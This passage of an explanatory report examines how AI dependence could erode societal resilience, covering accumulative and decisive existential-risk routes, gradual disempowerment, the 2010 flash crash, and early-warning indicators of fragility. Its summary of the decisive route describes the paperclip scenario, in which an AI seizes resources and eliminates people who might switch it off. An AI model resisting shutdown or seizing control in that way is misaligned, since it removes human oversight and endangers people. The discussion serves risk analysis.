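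These cases were chosen for their detailed records and their differences, so the percentage that involve accumulated fragility would not be a reliable estimate for failures in general. Suppose that accumulated fragility contributed to 100 of 1,000 failures. If investigators published detailed accounts of half of those 100 but only 5% of the other 900, readers would find 50 accounts of failures involving accumulation and 45 of other failures. Accumulation would appear to contribute to more than half of failures, when the true share is 10%.

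The bias could also be in the opposite direction. The NTSB had 20 months to look for organisational causes, whereas OpenAI published its account of GPT-4o within a week of starting to withdraw the update. A short investigation is more likely to stop at the trigger, and Anthropic's diagnosis changed in less than six weeks. To estimate the real share, researchers would have to draw failures at random from a reasonably complete list and investigate each one equally thoroughly.

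## Could accumulated fragility lead to a catastrophe?

Uber, OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate their failures and repair their systems because the courts, power grids and markets around them kept working. Some researchers worry that AI could gradually weaken those too. The worst outcome they consider is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover.

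Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one abrupt event ends humanity or its prospects, usually because a superintelligent system, far more capable than any person, pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. The standard illustration is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which takes over the world's resources to do so and eliminates anyone who might switch it off. On the accumulative route, which does not require a superintelligent system, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

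Kasirzadeh compares the two routes on three features of complex systems.

| Feature | Decisive route | Accumulative route |
|---|---|---|
| How effects grow | One system's actions spread rapidly through all of humanity | Local harms compound, often after a delay |
| How infrastructure is connected | A superintelligent system can reach everything it needs | Various AI systems are connected to some critical infrastructure |
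| How effects feed back | The system keeps advancing its own goals, and nothing restrains it | Changes in the economy, politics and society reinforce one another |

The difference affects which precautions would work. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025) points out that a technical limit on AI progress would not remove accumulative risk, which comes from how widely people use AI. Kasirzadeh also thinks the accumulative route connects two groups of researchers who often see themselves as rivals. Those who study existing harms, such as surveillance and disinformation, may be studying the early stages of the catastrophe the other group fears.

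### The "perfect storm"

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in a highly automated near future. Deepfakes have become almost impossible to recognise, and propagandists use them to deepen social divisions. Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that attack infrastructure. Governments use AI for mass surveillance, so people censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. Automated trading and deceptive financial products have made markets unstable. The collapse then proceeds in five steps:

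1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once and causes blackouts.
2. Financial markets, already unstable, crash.
3. The losses set off protests and riots, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. AI systems in healthcare and communications, whose errors had been minor, start to fail badly as conditions change.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

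The scenario shows how one kind of damage could make another worse, but it is less useful for showing that accumulation matters, because its trigger is so large. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could be enough once society is fragile, but a simultaneous attack on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A better illustration would apply the same small shock to a weakened society and a healthy one, and explain why only the weakened one collapsed.

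One of the two objections she considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage can be permanent.

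The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is an advantage because it encourages people to study how risks interact. That is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't make the hypothesis easier to test. She acknowledges that researchers still need simulations, ways to monitor the combined effects of incidents, and thresholds for when the damage becomes critical. She also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one, but both could still be very unlikely.

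### Losing influence without a collapse

AI could also cause lasting harm to a society that never becomes fragile. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them do so.

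A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, depends less on its citizens' work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Redistributing the AI companies' profits would keep people fed, but it would also make them dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because it addresses an economic problem by relying more on politics.

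They describe two degrees of disempowerment, neither of which requires a trigger or a collapse. In the milder one, the economy grows quickly and people remain wealthy, but they control a shrinking share of economic and political decisions. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

Measures of fragility could therefore miss this process completely. An economy run by AI might recover from power cuts and market crashes faster than today's does, which would make it more resilient by the usual definition, even if its citizens had almost no say in it. Kulveit and colleagues propose different measures, including the shares of national income that go to human labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation.

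Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests mainly on incentives. Competition gives companies and states a reason to replace people with AI even if everyone would prefer that nobody did. The weakest step is the claim that people would then be unable to reverse the change through voting, ownership or law. Oil states offer only a partial test of that claim because no society has yet been able to do without people in its security forces. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian governments have needed them.

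### Common dependence

Kasirzadeh's scenario requires many systems to fail at about the same time. If organisations fail independently, this is extremely unlikely. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system is out of action 1% of the time. The chance that all ten are out at once is

0.01^10 = 10^−20.

If all ten hospitals use the same provider, and it is down 1% of the time, they all lose their systems together 1% of the time. This is common dependence, in which organisations that look separate rely on the same model or provider, so their failures are correlated.

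On average, each hospital has the same downtime as before. At least one hospital has an outage 9.6% of the time with separate systems, compared with 1% when they share a provider. A regulator who counted days with outages would see an improvement, even though patients could no longer go to another hospital during an outage.

As with layers of defence, even a small shared weakness accounts for most of the risk that everything fails together. If each of ten hospitals is down 1% of the time, and one hundredth of that downtime comes from a shared provider, all ten are down together at least 0.01% of the time. That is 10^16 times as often as if their outages were independent.

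There is good evidence that shared components can cause correlated failures. The faulty security update that Kroll and colleagues describe crashed computers worldwide, and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found that different AI models often failed visual tasks for the same reason. Neither case shows how many hospitals, banks or power companies would stop working if one AI provider failed. To find out, a regulator would have to ask organisations which providers they use, which other providers those providers rely on, and how long their staff could work if a provider failed.

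Sharing a system also has benefits, because a large provider may be more reliable than ten small ones and a single repair fixes the problem for everyone. An organisation can keep much of these benefits by using the shared system for routine work and practising a manual alternative for essential services.

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cause a sudden failure that spread across US financial markets. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official account by the markets' two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on or insure against movements in an index of 500 large American companies.

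At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As prices fell, other traders bought and resold contracts rapidly, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy had dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, as designed when pending orders threatened to cause an excessive fall. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, but many individual shares kept falling because they had few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. CNNMoney (2010) reported that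 the Dow Jones index of leading shares had dropped by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion. By 3:08, most prices had recovered.

The large order was the trigger in the official account, and thin liquidity was the condition that preceded it. Liquidity is how easily traders can buy or sell at close to the current price. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton (2010) wrote that economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day and that liquidity was falling by mid-afternoon, before the sale began. The figure of less than 1% can't show how thin the market was at that point, because it was measured after 13 minutes of heavy selling. An investigator would need the figure for 2:31 to separate the existing condition from the effect of the trigger.

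The same program did no harm once enough buyers had returned. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it kept selling until 2:51 while prices were rising. If it sold all 75,000 contracts, it sold about 40,000 of them in those last few minutes, more than during the crash.

Part of the market's weakness existed even on calm days. Kirilenko and colleagues examined the traders who normally buy from sellers and soon resell, and found that their combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days studied, less than a tenth of the large order. The fastest of these traders did not change their trading pattern during the crash. These traders' limited capacity was built into the market, while the loss of other buyers during the day was closer to accumulated fragility, though it developed over hours instead of years.

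The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the importance of the order. In a reply reposted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it wrote that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of volume while it ran. The second figure is weak evidence, because the program was set to stay near 9% however much it disturbed the market. CME Group (2010) also said that its markets had worked properly. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the five-second pause supports the claim that its safeguards worked.

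Other researchers emphasise different causes. Kirilenko and colleagues cite one study that found abnormal trading patterns hours before the crash, and another that suggests the usual link between E-mini prices and a fund tracking the same shares may have broken down. In 2015, the CFTC said that the trader Navinder Sarao had contributed to the crash, and CME Group said it might review its position (Fox Business, *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*). The regulators based part of the official account on an early version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, so the paper does not independently confirm that account.

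Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit", and the evidence fits that view. The evidence also supports two parts of Kasirzadeh's argument, because automated systems reinforced one another's effects and the failure spread from one market to others. But the trigger was large, and the market recovered in about half an hour. Buyers with money were waiting outside the falling market, and the crash had not destroyed anything they needed in order to return.

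### From incidents to civilisation

Definitions of "catastrophe" differ in how much harm they require. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. A long failure of power, payments and hospitals in several countries could meet Chin's definition, and shared dependence on the same systems makes such a failure easier to imagine. An existential catastrophe would also have to make recovery permanently impossible.

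The evidence gets much weaker at each larger scale. Companies have documented how their own AI systems failed, and regulators have documented a cascade across financial markets, but there is no record of AI incidents wearing down a whole society. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which applies the idea to people's repeated conversations with chatbots, describes its scenario as illustrative and not as evidence that such a decline happens everywhere.

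Whether small disruptions accumulate depends on how much people repair between them. Suppose a society has 100 units of safety margin, each shock removes five, and people restore a fixed share of the total loss before the next one:

- If they restore nothing, the margin is gone after 20 shocks.
- If they restore 4% of the loss each time, it lasts until the 40th shock.
- If they restore half, the loss never exceeds ten units, however many shocks arrive.

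More frequent AI incidents would therefore cause a collapse only if they did damage faster than people could repair it, or if AI also slowed repairs. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, repair slows because distrust prevents governments from restoring order. This step of the scenario needs evidence most.

History gives some reason to expect recovery. Societies survived the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million worldwide. Grey and Segerie mention both, and cite a researcher who argued that an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely improbable. People can adapt as well as rebuild, so a second shock of the same kind may do less damage. For example, a mistaken deletion at Railway would do less damage now.

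These precedents have limits. Medieval farmers did not need a distant company's software to plant the next crop, whereas engineers who rely on AI to run a power grid may also rely on it to restart one. A historical record that contains only recoveries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a permanent collapse of global civilisation would have left no historians to record it.

Recovering from small failures can also hide the fact that a system's safety margin is shrinking. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks that kept less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures caused little harm and did not lead to stricter rules. When a large shock came, the same links between banks spread it. If AI risk follows this pattern, waiting for a moderate accident to prompt reform may not work.

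She adds that decisions about AI tend to look safe when considered one at a time. If each of 1,000 deployments independently adds a 0.01% chance of disaster, someone assessing any one of them will probably approve it, but together the deployments create a risk of about 9.5%. A rule that requires caution only above a certain level of risk would never apply unless regulators assessed the deployments as a group.

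The accumulative hypothesis is testable only if some observation could count against it. One candidate is how long societies take to recover, which tipping-point researchers also measure. For every major outage at a large AI provider, researchers could record how many organisations had to stop work, how long they took to return to normal and whether the failure spread to other industries. If reliance on AI grew for ten years while outages of similar size spread no further and organisations recovered just as quickly, that would be evidence against the claim that AI is eroding society's resilience. Slower recovery would support the claim, unless organisations that use little AI had also become slower to recover.

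As with Vredenburgh's banks, a good record of recovery would not rule out a catastrophe. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate whether banks would survive a severe shock. Governments could similarly ask hospitals and power companies to work for a day without their main AI provider. Vredenburgh notes that researchers still have to develop such measures for AI.

Passing that test would be weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, because a society can recover well from outages while its citizens lose influence. Stronger evidence might come from a country where AI had taken over most paid work but voters could still force through policies that its government and largest companies opposed.

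## Can loss of resilience be measured before failure?

Large outages are too rare to show from year to year whether a society is recovering more slowly, but small disturbances hit most systems all the time. The speed of recovery from these small disturbances could serve as a fragility indicator, a quantity measured before failure that changes as the safety margin shrinks. Many systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, an effect researchers call critical slowing down. This slowing can appear after disturbances far too small to threaten the system, whereas the early warning in the shock-and-margin model came from near misses.

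### Why fluctuations grow as recovery slows

Let x(t) be a system's distance from its normal state at time t. A simple model of its fluctuations is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise,

where a is between 0 and 1, and the noise is a new random disturbance at each step, with an average of zero and a variance of s². The number a is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. As a approaches 1, recovery takes longer and longer. At 1 the system no longer returns to normal, and above 1 even a tiny disturbance grows by itself.

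Two ordinary statistics reveal a. The first is the variance V, which measures how widely x fluctuates. The new noise is unrelated to the current value of x, so the variances of the two terms add up. Once the fluctuations have settled down,

V = a²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1 − a²).

The second is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each reading and the next. The covariance of x(t+1) and x(t) is aV, because the noise contributes nothing to it. Dividing by V gives an autocorrelation of a.

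| a (also the autocorrelation) | Steps to lose half of a disturbance | Variance, in multiples of s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

The disturbances are equally large in every row. The variance rises because each disturbance lasts longer and later ones add to it.

An analyst can calculate both statistics without knowing how the system works or where its tipping point is, which is the main attraction of the method. But both can mislead. If the typical disturbance doubles in size while a stays at 0.5, the variance rises to 5.33 times the original s², almost the same as when a rises to 0.9. Autocorrelation would distinguish these cases, but it fails when the disturbances are themselves correlated, as when one hot day tends to follow another. Suppose half of each disturbance carries over into the next. A system with a = 0.5 then has an autocorrelation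 of

(0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.8,

even though it recovers as quickly as before. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) treats false slowing from correlated noise as the sharpest available test of any theory of early warnings.

Estimating autocorrelation also takes many readings. With n readings and a true autocorrelation of a, the typical error is roughly √((1 − a²)/n). For a = 0.5 and 100 readings, that is about 0.09, so an analyst could easily miss a real rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

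### Balancing a pole

Engineers at Delft University of Technology have tested the method on machines whose software constantly corrects their movements. Such software can hide damage by compensating for it until it no longer can. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) simulates a cart that moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. The engineers varied the force tipping the pole over from 0.5 to 3 times its normal strength and ran 100 simulations at each setting. They compared the pole's average error, or distance from vertical, with the autocorrelation of the force driving the cart.

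| Tipping factor | Average error, in radians | Median autocorrelation | Runs in which the pole fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0029 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.0024 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.0103 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3.0 | 0.544 | Not given | 98% |

Between 0.5 and 2.0 the error shows no trend, while the autocorrelation rises from 0.73 to 0.79. An operator who checked only how well the cart was balancing the pole would have noticed nothing. At 2.5 the error has more than tripled, so the operator could see that something was wrong without the autocorrelation.

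Each autocorrelation estimate used 32 readings, which by the formula above gives a typical error of about 0.12, twice the entire early rise. The trend is visible because the medians combine many estimates. Reducing the typical error of a single estimate to 0.01 would take about 4,700 readings. The simulated cart produced that many in 47 seconds, but a system measured once a day would need almost 13 years.

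A second simulation shows why autocorrelation can't be used to measure how close a system is to failure. The engineers made the cart lighter, so it moved too fast for its controller. With a cart of 0.2 kg, the median autocorrelation was 0.79, the average error was 0.018 radians and the pole fell in 1% of runs. In the first simulation, the same autocorrelation occurred with a normal error and no falls.

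### Drones with damaged propellers

The Delft engineers had already tried the method on real drones with Scheffer, the ecologist who studied sudden shifts in lakes and reefs. For *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025), they flew a four-rotor drone 247 times, either undamaged or with 10% or 15% damage to one propeller. The drone consistently lost control at 30% damage and occasionally lost it at 15% in demanding flights. The researchers measured rotor speeds, which reflect the software's corrections, and calculated their autocorrelation over periods of 0.6 seconds. Each flight produced four median autocorrelations, one for each rotor.

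They compared damaged and undamaged flights using a statistic called the probability of superiority. Pick one median at random from the damaged flights (A) and one from the undamaged flights (B). The statistic is the chance that A is higher, counting a tie as half:

P(A > B) + ½P(A = B).

A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to have higher readings, and a value of 1 means that every damaged reading is higher than every undamaged one. The value was 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%. At 10% damage, therefore, the undamaged drone would have the higher reading about 41% of the time. Both differences between the groups were statistically significant, but that doesn't mean one reading can identify a damaged drone.

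Suppose 50 drones in a fleet of 1,000 have 15% damage, and the readings in each group follow bell curves of equal width. If the operator sets an alarm that goes off for 5% of undamaged drones, a probability of superiority of 0.76 means it would go off for about 26% of damaged ones. The alarm would flag 13 damaged drones and 48 undamaged ones, so nearly four in five alarms would be false.

Even so, the alarm might be worth having. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on climate tipping points, argues that the skill of a warning system depends on the costs and benefits of acting on it. Suppose inspecting a drone costs $100 and finding damage saves $1,000 on average. Inspecting the whole fleet would cost $100,000 and save $50,000. Inspecting only the 61 flagged drones would cost $6,100 and save $13,000. If inspections were free, the operator would inspect every drone and would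 not need the alarm.

The figures of 0.59 and 0.76 probably understate what a more targeted measurement could achieve. The researchers included readings from undamaged rotors on damaged drones, because an operator would usually not know which rotor was faulty. Most of the rise came from the damaged rotor. Damage was also easier to detect in the rear rotors than in the front ones, probably because the battery sat at the back and made the rear rotors work harder.

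The study's 247 flights are good evidence that autocorrelation rises with damage, but the study did not test whether the method can predict a crash. None of the flights ended in a crash, the researchers damaged the propellers between flights, and they calculated the autocorrelations afterwards. Testing whether the method gives early warning would require following drones as damage built up in use and recording how long before each loss of control an alarm went off.

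Other limits would matter even if such a trial succeeded:

- **The method needs a healthy baseline.** Readings depend on how the analyst processes the data, so only a change from normal is meaningful. A drone that was close to failure when it left the factory might crash before any change appeared.
- **A rise does not show how near failure is or what is causing it.** The operator would know only that something had changed.
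- **Sudden faults give no warning.** A propeller that snaps in mid-flight does not pass through a period of slower recovery.
- **Changing conditions can look like damage.** In the published version of the drone study, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, report that the effect of 10% damage was hard to distinguish from that of wind. The effect of 15% damage was still visible in wind.

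A weakness can also go undetected during gentle use. In further flights for the September paper, a drone that had lost 14.5% of one rotor's thrust had the same autocorrelation as an undamaged one while hovering. Its autocorrelation was higher only when it flew a figure of eight, which it still completed. At a loss of 21.5%, the drone's autocorrelation was clearly higher even while hovering, and it crashed in three of five figure-of-eight flights and flew out of control during the other two.

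### False alarms in beehives

Ecologists have looked for critical slowing down in the field, where they can't replace a failed part and run the system again. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied temperatures inside ten Italian beehives. Five were infested with a parasitic mite and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The researchers scored each indicator by its AUC, which here is the chance that a collapsing hive shows a stronger warning trend than a surviving one. As with the probability of superiority, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

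| Indicator | AUC, daily temperatures | AUC, temperatures every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Ten hives are too few for precise figures, but the pattern is discouraging. Autocorrelation and variance often rose in hives that later collapsed, as tipping-point theory predicts, but similar trends appeared in hives that survived. A researcher who examined only the collapsed hives could have concluded that the method worked. The best indicator was a falling average temperature, which a beekeeper could track without using the theory.

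Part of the problem was that hive temperature didn't reliably track colony size. It sometimes stayed stable while the colony shrank, or fell while the colony was stable or growing. The temperature fluctuations were also strongly correlated over time, which can produce misleading autocorrelations. Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony heading for collapse. One year of simulated data produced no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they took readings. With a much longer record, the signal took about 1,600 days to appear, which is far longer than a beekeeper could wait.

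### Collapses that happen by chance

Studies of past collapses can make an indicator look better than it is. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so nothing was pushing them towards a tipping point. In their sample, 266 populations still collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, these populations were more likely than otherwise identical ones to show rising variance or autocorrelation.

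A population collapses by chance only if it suffers several losses close together. These losses widen the fluctuations and make each reading resemble the one before, which is the same pattern that slow recovery produces. Such collapses should not count as successful predictions, because at the time of the forecast each population was still more likely to recover, and an identical population with the same trend usually would have recovered.

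This is a statistical version of the hindsight problem that affects research on organisational drift. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with many copies of a system avoid this problem because researchers also see the copies that survive. They also tried fitting an explicit model of a system approaching a tipping point. This method gave no false signals in the 266 cases, but they warn that it may also be vulnerable to the problem.

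Researchers can introduce a similar bias through their own choices. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that choosing measurements, filters and thresholds because they fit past tipping events can produce false alarms and missed warnings in future. If an analyst tries 20 useless indicators, each with an independent 5% chance of seeming to predict a past collapse, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to work. An analyst can guard against this by fixing the indicator and threshold before testing them on cases that weren't used to choose them.

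Changes in noise cause false alarms too. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, compared simulated systems that were approaching a tipping point with others in which only the noise rose and fell. In most comparisons, variance distinguished the two about as well as chance (an AUC of about 0.5). A neural network did much better by detecting flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states before settling in one. But when tested on five real records that contained flickering, it missed two.

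A system can also tip without giving a useful warning. Lohmann (2026) explains in *Predicting tipping points* that early-warning signals accompany tipping points in systems that closely follow a slowly changing steady state, but a rapidly changing climate may not follow one closely. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) adds that when a system has several interacting variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) concluded that critical slowing down does not precede every abrupt shift and can occur without one. The absence of a warning signal is therefore weak evidence of safety unless researchers already know that the system slows down before it fails.

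### Can an AI feedback loop collapse without warning?

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, claim that this kind of monitoring is useless for an important class of AI systems, models that train repeatedly on their own output. If such a model favours its most common outputs, the next round of training reinforces them, and its outputs can eventually lose most of their variety.

In Truong and Truong's model, variety collapses when the sampling temperature, T, falls below 1 − β, where β is the share of training data that comes from outside the loop and restores variety. A lower temperature favours likely outputs more strongly. Truong and Truong calculate that the loss happens in a sudden jump and is hard to reverse, and they conclude that variance and autocorrelation give no advance warning.

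That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own equations. When the model's output is still varied, the share of a small disturbance that remains after one round of training is (1 − β)/T, which is the same quantity as a in the simple model above. With 10% outside data, this share is 0.75 at a temperature of 1.2, 0.90 at 1.0 and 0.99 at 0.91, and it reaches 1 at the tipping point of 0.9. Recovery should therefore slow before the collapse. A sudden jump doesn't rule out a warning either, since critical slowing down is expected before many of the abrupt shifts that ecologists study.

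The claim could still be true in practice for other reasons. Truong and Truong cite a study in which models lost their variety after five to nine rounds of training, far too few readings to estimate an autocorrelation. They calculate that the settings in that study were past the tipping point from the start. If so, there was no gradual approach to detect, and the developers would have done better to calculate the threshold beforehand.

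### How harm changes under stress

Detecting critical slowing down requires a long series of readings. A second approach is to vary the stress on a system and measure how the harm changes. The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and the mathematician Raphael Douady define fragility by this response. A fragile system is harmed more by an increase in stress than it is helped by an equal decrease, so variation harms it even if the average stress stays the same.

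Taleb and other colleagues turned the idea into a simple heuristic. Average the loss at slightly higher and slightly lower stress, then subtract the loss at normal stress. If L(s) is the loss at stress s, and d is a small change in stress, the curvature is

½[L(s + d) + L(s − d)] − L(s).

A positive result means harm accelerates as stress rises, while a result of zero means harm rises at a constant rate, at least over the range tested.

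Imagine a company whose staff check deletion requests from AI agents. The staff normally receive 100 requests an hour, and the company also tests them at 80 and 120.

| Requests per hour | Bad deletions approved per day, January | Bad deletions approved per day, June |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 120 | 6 | 14 |
| Curvature | ½(6 + 4) − 5 = 0 | ½(14 + 4) − 5 = 4 |

At the normal workload, January and June look identical. But if the workload alternated between 80 and 120, staff would approve an average of nine bad deletions a day in June, compared with five in January. The company can see that it has lost safety margin without waiting for a disaster.

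The result depends on how far the company varies the workload. If staff begin to struggle only above 110 requests, testing them at 90 and 110 would give a curvature of zero in June too. Random variation also makes short tests imprecise. If bad deletions occur independently, one day at each workload gives a curvature of 4 with a typical error of about 3. Twenty days at each workload would reduce the error to 0.7.

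Curvature is also less useful when the only possible outcomes are survival and complete failure. In the shock-and-margin model, widening and narrowing the margin by one unit gives a curvature equal to about 54% of the failure rate at any margin. Measuring it would therefore be no easier than measuring the failure rate. The heuristic works best when a system shows smaller losses, such as errors or delays, before it breaks.

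### Five teams of language models under stress

*When Stress Becomes Signal* (De la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez, 2026), by researchers at the bank Santander, applies a related idea to groups of language models that work together. It introduces a method called CAFE (Cognitive Antifragility Framework for Evaluation). "Antifragile" is Taleb's word for something that benefits from stress. The researchers wrote 50 questions about risks at banks and made ten harder versions of each by adding contradictions, excess detail, ambiguity or outdated information. They put the questions to five systems: a single model, a group of specialists, a debate, a debate with an adaptive controller, and several independent analysts whose answers another model combined.

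An automatic judge scored every answer. Average quality fell by 32% to 35% on the harder questions, so none of the systems benefited from stress. Quality fell least for the single model and most for the independent analysts, though the differences were small.

CAFE's main result is a positive "Jensen gap" for all five systems. The gap is the spread of the stress a system effectively experienced, as estimated from its scores, minus the spread of the stress actually applied. To make this estimate, CAFE fitted an equation that predicts the judge's scores from the amount of each kind of stress, then worked backwards from the scores of each answer. The gap does not measure harm, although its name comes from the mathematics that also underlies Taleb's heuristic.

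A positive gap therefore means that the reconstructed stress varied more than the applied stress. De la Chica and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a future system could learn from its difficulties, but say clearly that it does not show improvement. The independent analysts had the largest gap and the largest fall in quality, so a reader who took a large gap as evidence of safety would choose the system whose quality had fallen most.

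Measurement error may also explain part of the gap. The fitted equations explained less than half of the variation in the judge's scores on average, so the reconstructed stress is imprecise, and independent errors would widen its spread. The applied stress had a spread of 0.186, and the reconstructed stress for the single model had a spread of 0.265. Errors with a variance of 0.08 would account for the difference. Applying the same procedure to simulated scores from a system that has nothing to learn from stress could test this explanation.

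The same data could provide a measure closer to Taleb's. The fitted equations include squared terms, which estimate whether quality falls faster as each kind of stress increases. CAFE uses these terms only as a step towards reconstructing stress. Reported on their own, they would show which systems were closest to a sharp decline and which kind of stress would cause it. This study tested each system only once, so researchers would have to repeat the measurement as a system changed to find out whether it was becoming more fragile.

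## Which indicators could work for deployed AI systems?

A company that runs AI agents needs measurements it can repeat every week and act on. To be usable, a fragility indicator has to meet four requirements:

1. It changes before harm occurs, early enough for someone to act.
2. It tracks the safety margin, not just current performance.
3. It has known error rates, both for missing systems near failure and for flagging healthy ones.
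4. A set level leads to a set action.

A car's fuel gauge meets all four requirements. Its reading falls well before the engine stops, drivers know roughly how far to trust it, and the warning light means they should refuel. A speedometer fails the second because a car can go just as fast on a nearly empty tank.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the fourth requirement by sorting reactors into five performance categories. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that five reactors were in the second category for 2025. Reactors in that category receive extra inspections and follow-up repairs. OpenAI's staff had no such rule when the June alert arrived, so they had to decide whether the alert justified stopping the run.

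### How steadily does an agent behave?

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics for agents, grouped under four properties that they took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Property | Metrics | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Repeated runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changes of format, rewording | Accuracy with and without the disturbance |
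| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | The agent's actions and rules such as checking a customer's identity |

A well-calibrated agent is right on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

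Outcome consistency shows how such a metric works. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that handles a refund correctly in three of five attempts has p = 0.6 and scores 0.04. Four successes give 0.36, and five give 1. No successes also give 1, because failing every time is as consistent as succeeding every time. The final score is the average over all tasks.

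Accuracy doesn't measure whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Two agents can both be 60% accurate when one always solves the same 60% of its tasks and the other has a 60% chance on every task. Only the first agent's operator can learn which tasks to give to a person.

The same formula makes outcome consistency risky as a fragility indicator. If an agent's success rate on a task falls from 50% to 10%, its consistency rises from 0 to 0.64. An operator would have to track accuracy as well to know whether a rise in consistency was an improvement. Scores can also be compared only if they use the same number of attempts per task. With five attempts per task, an agent that succeeds half the time at random scores 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

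Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved and newer models broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

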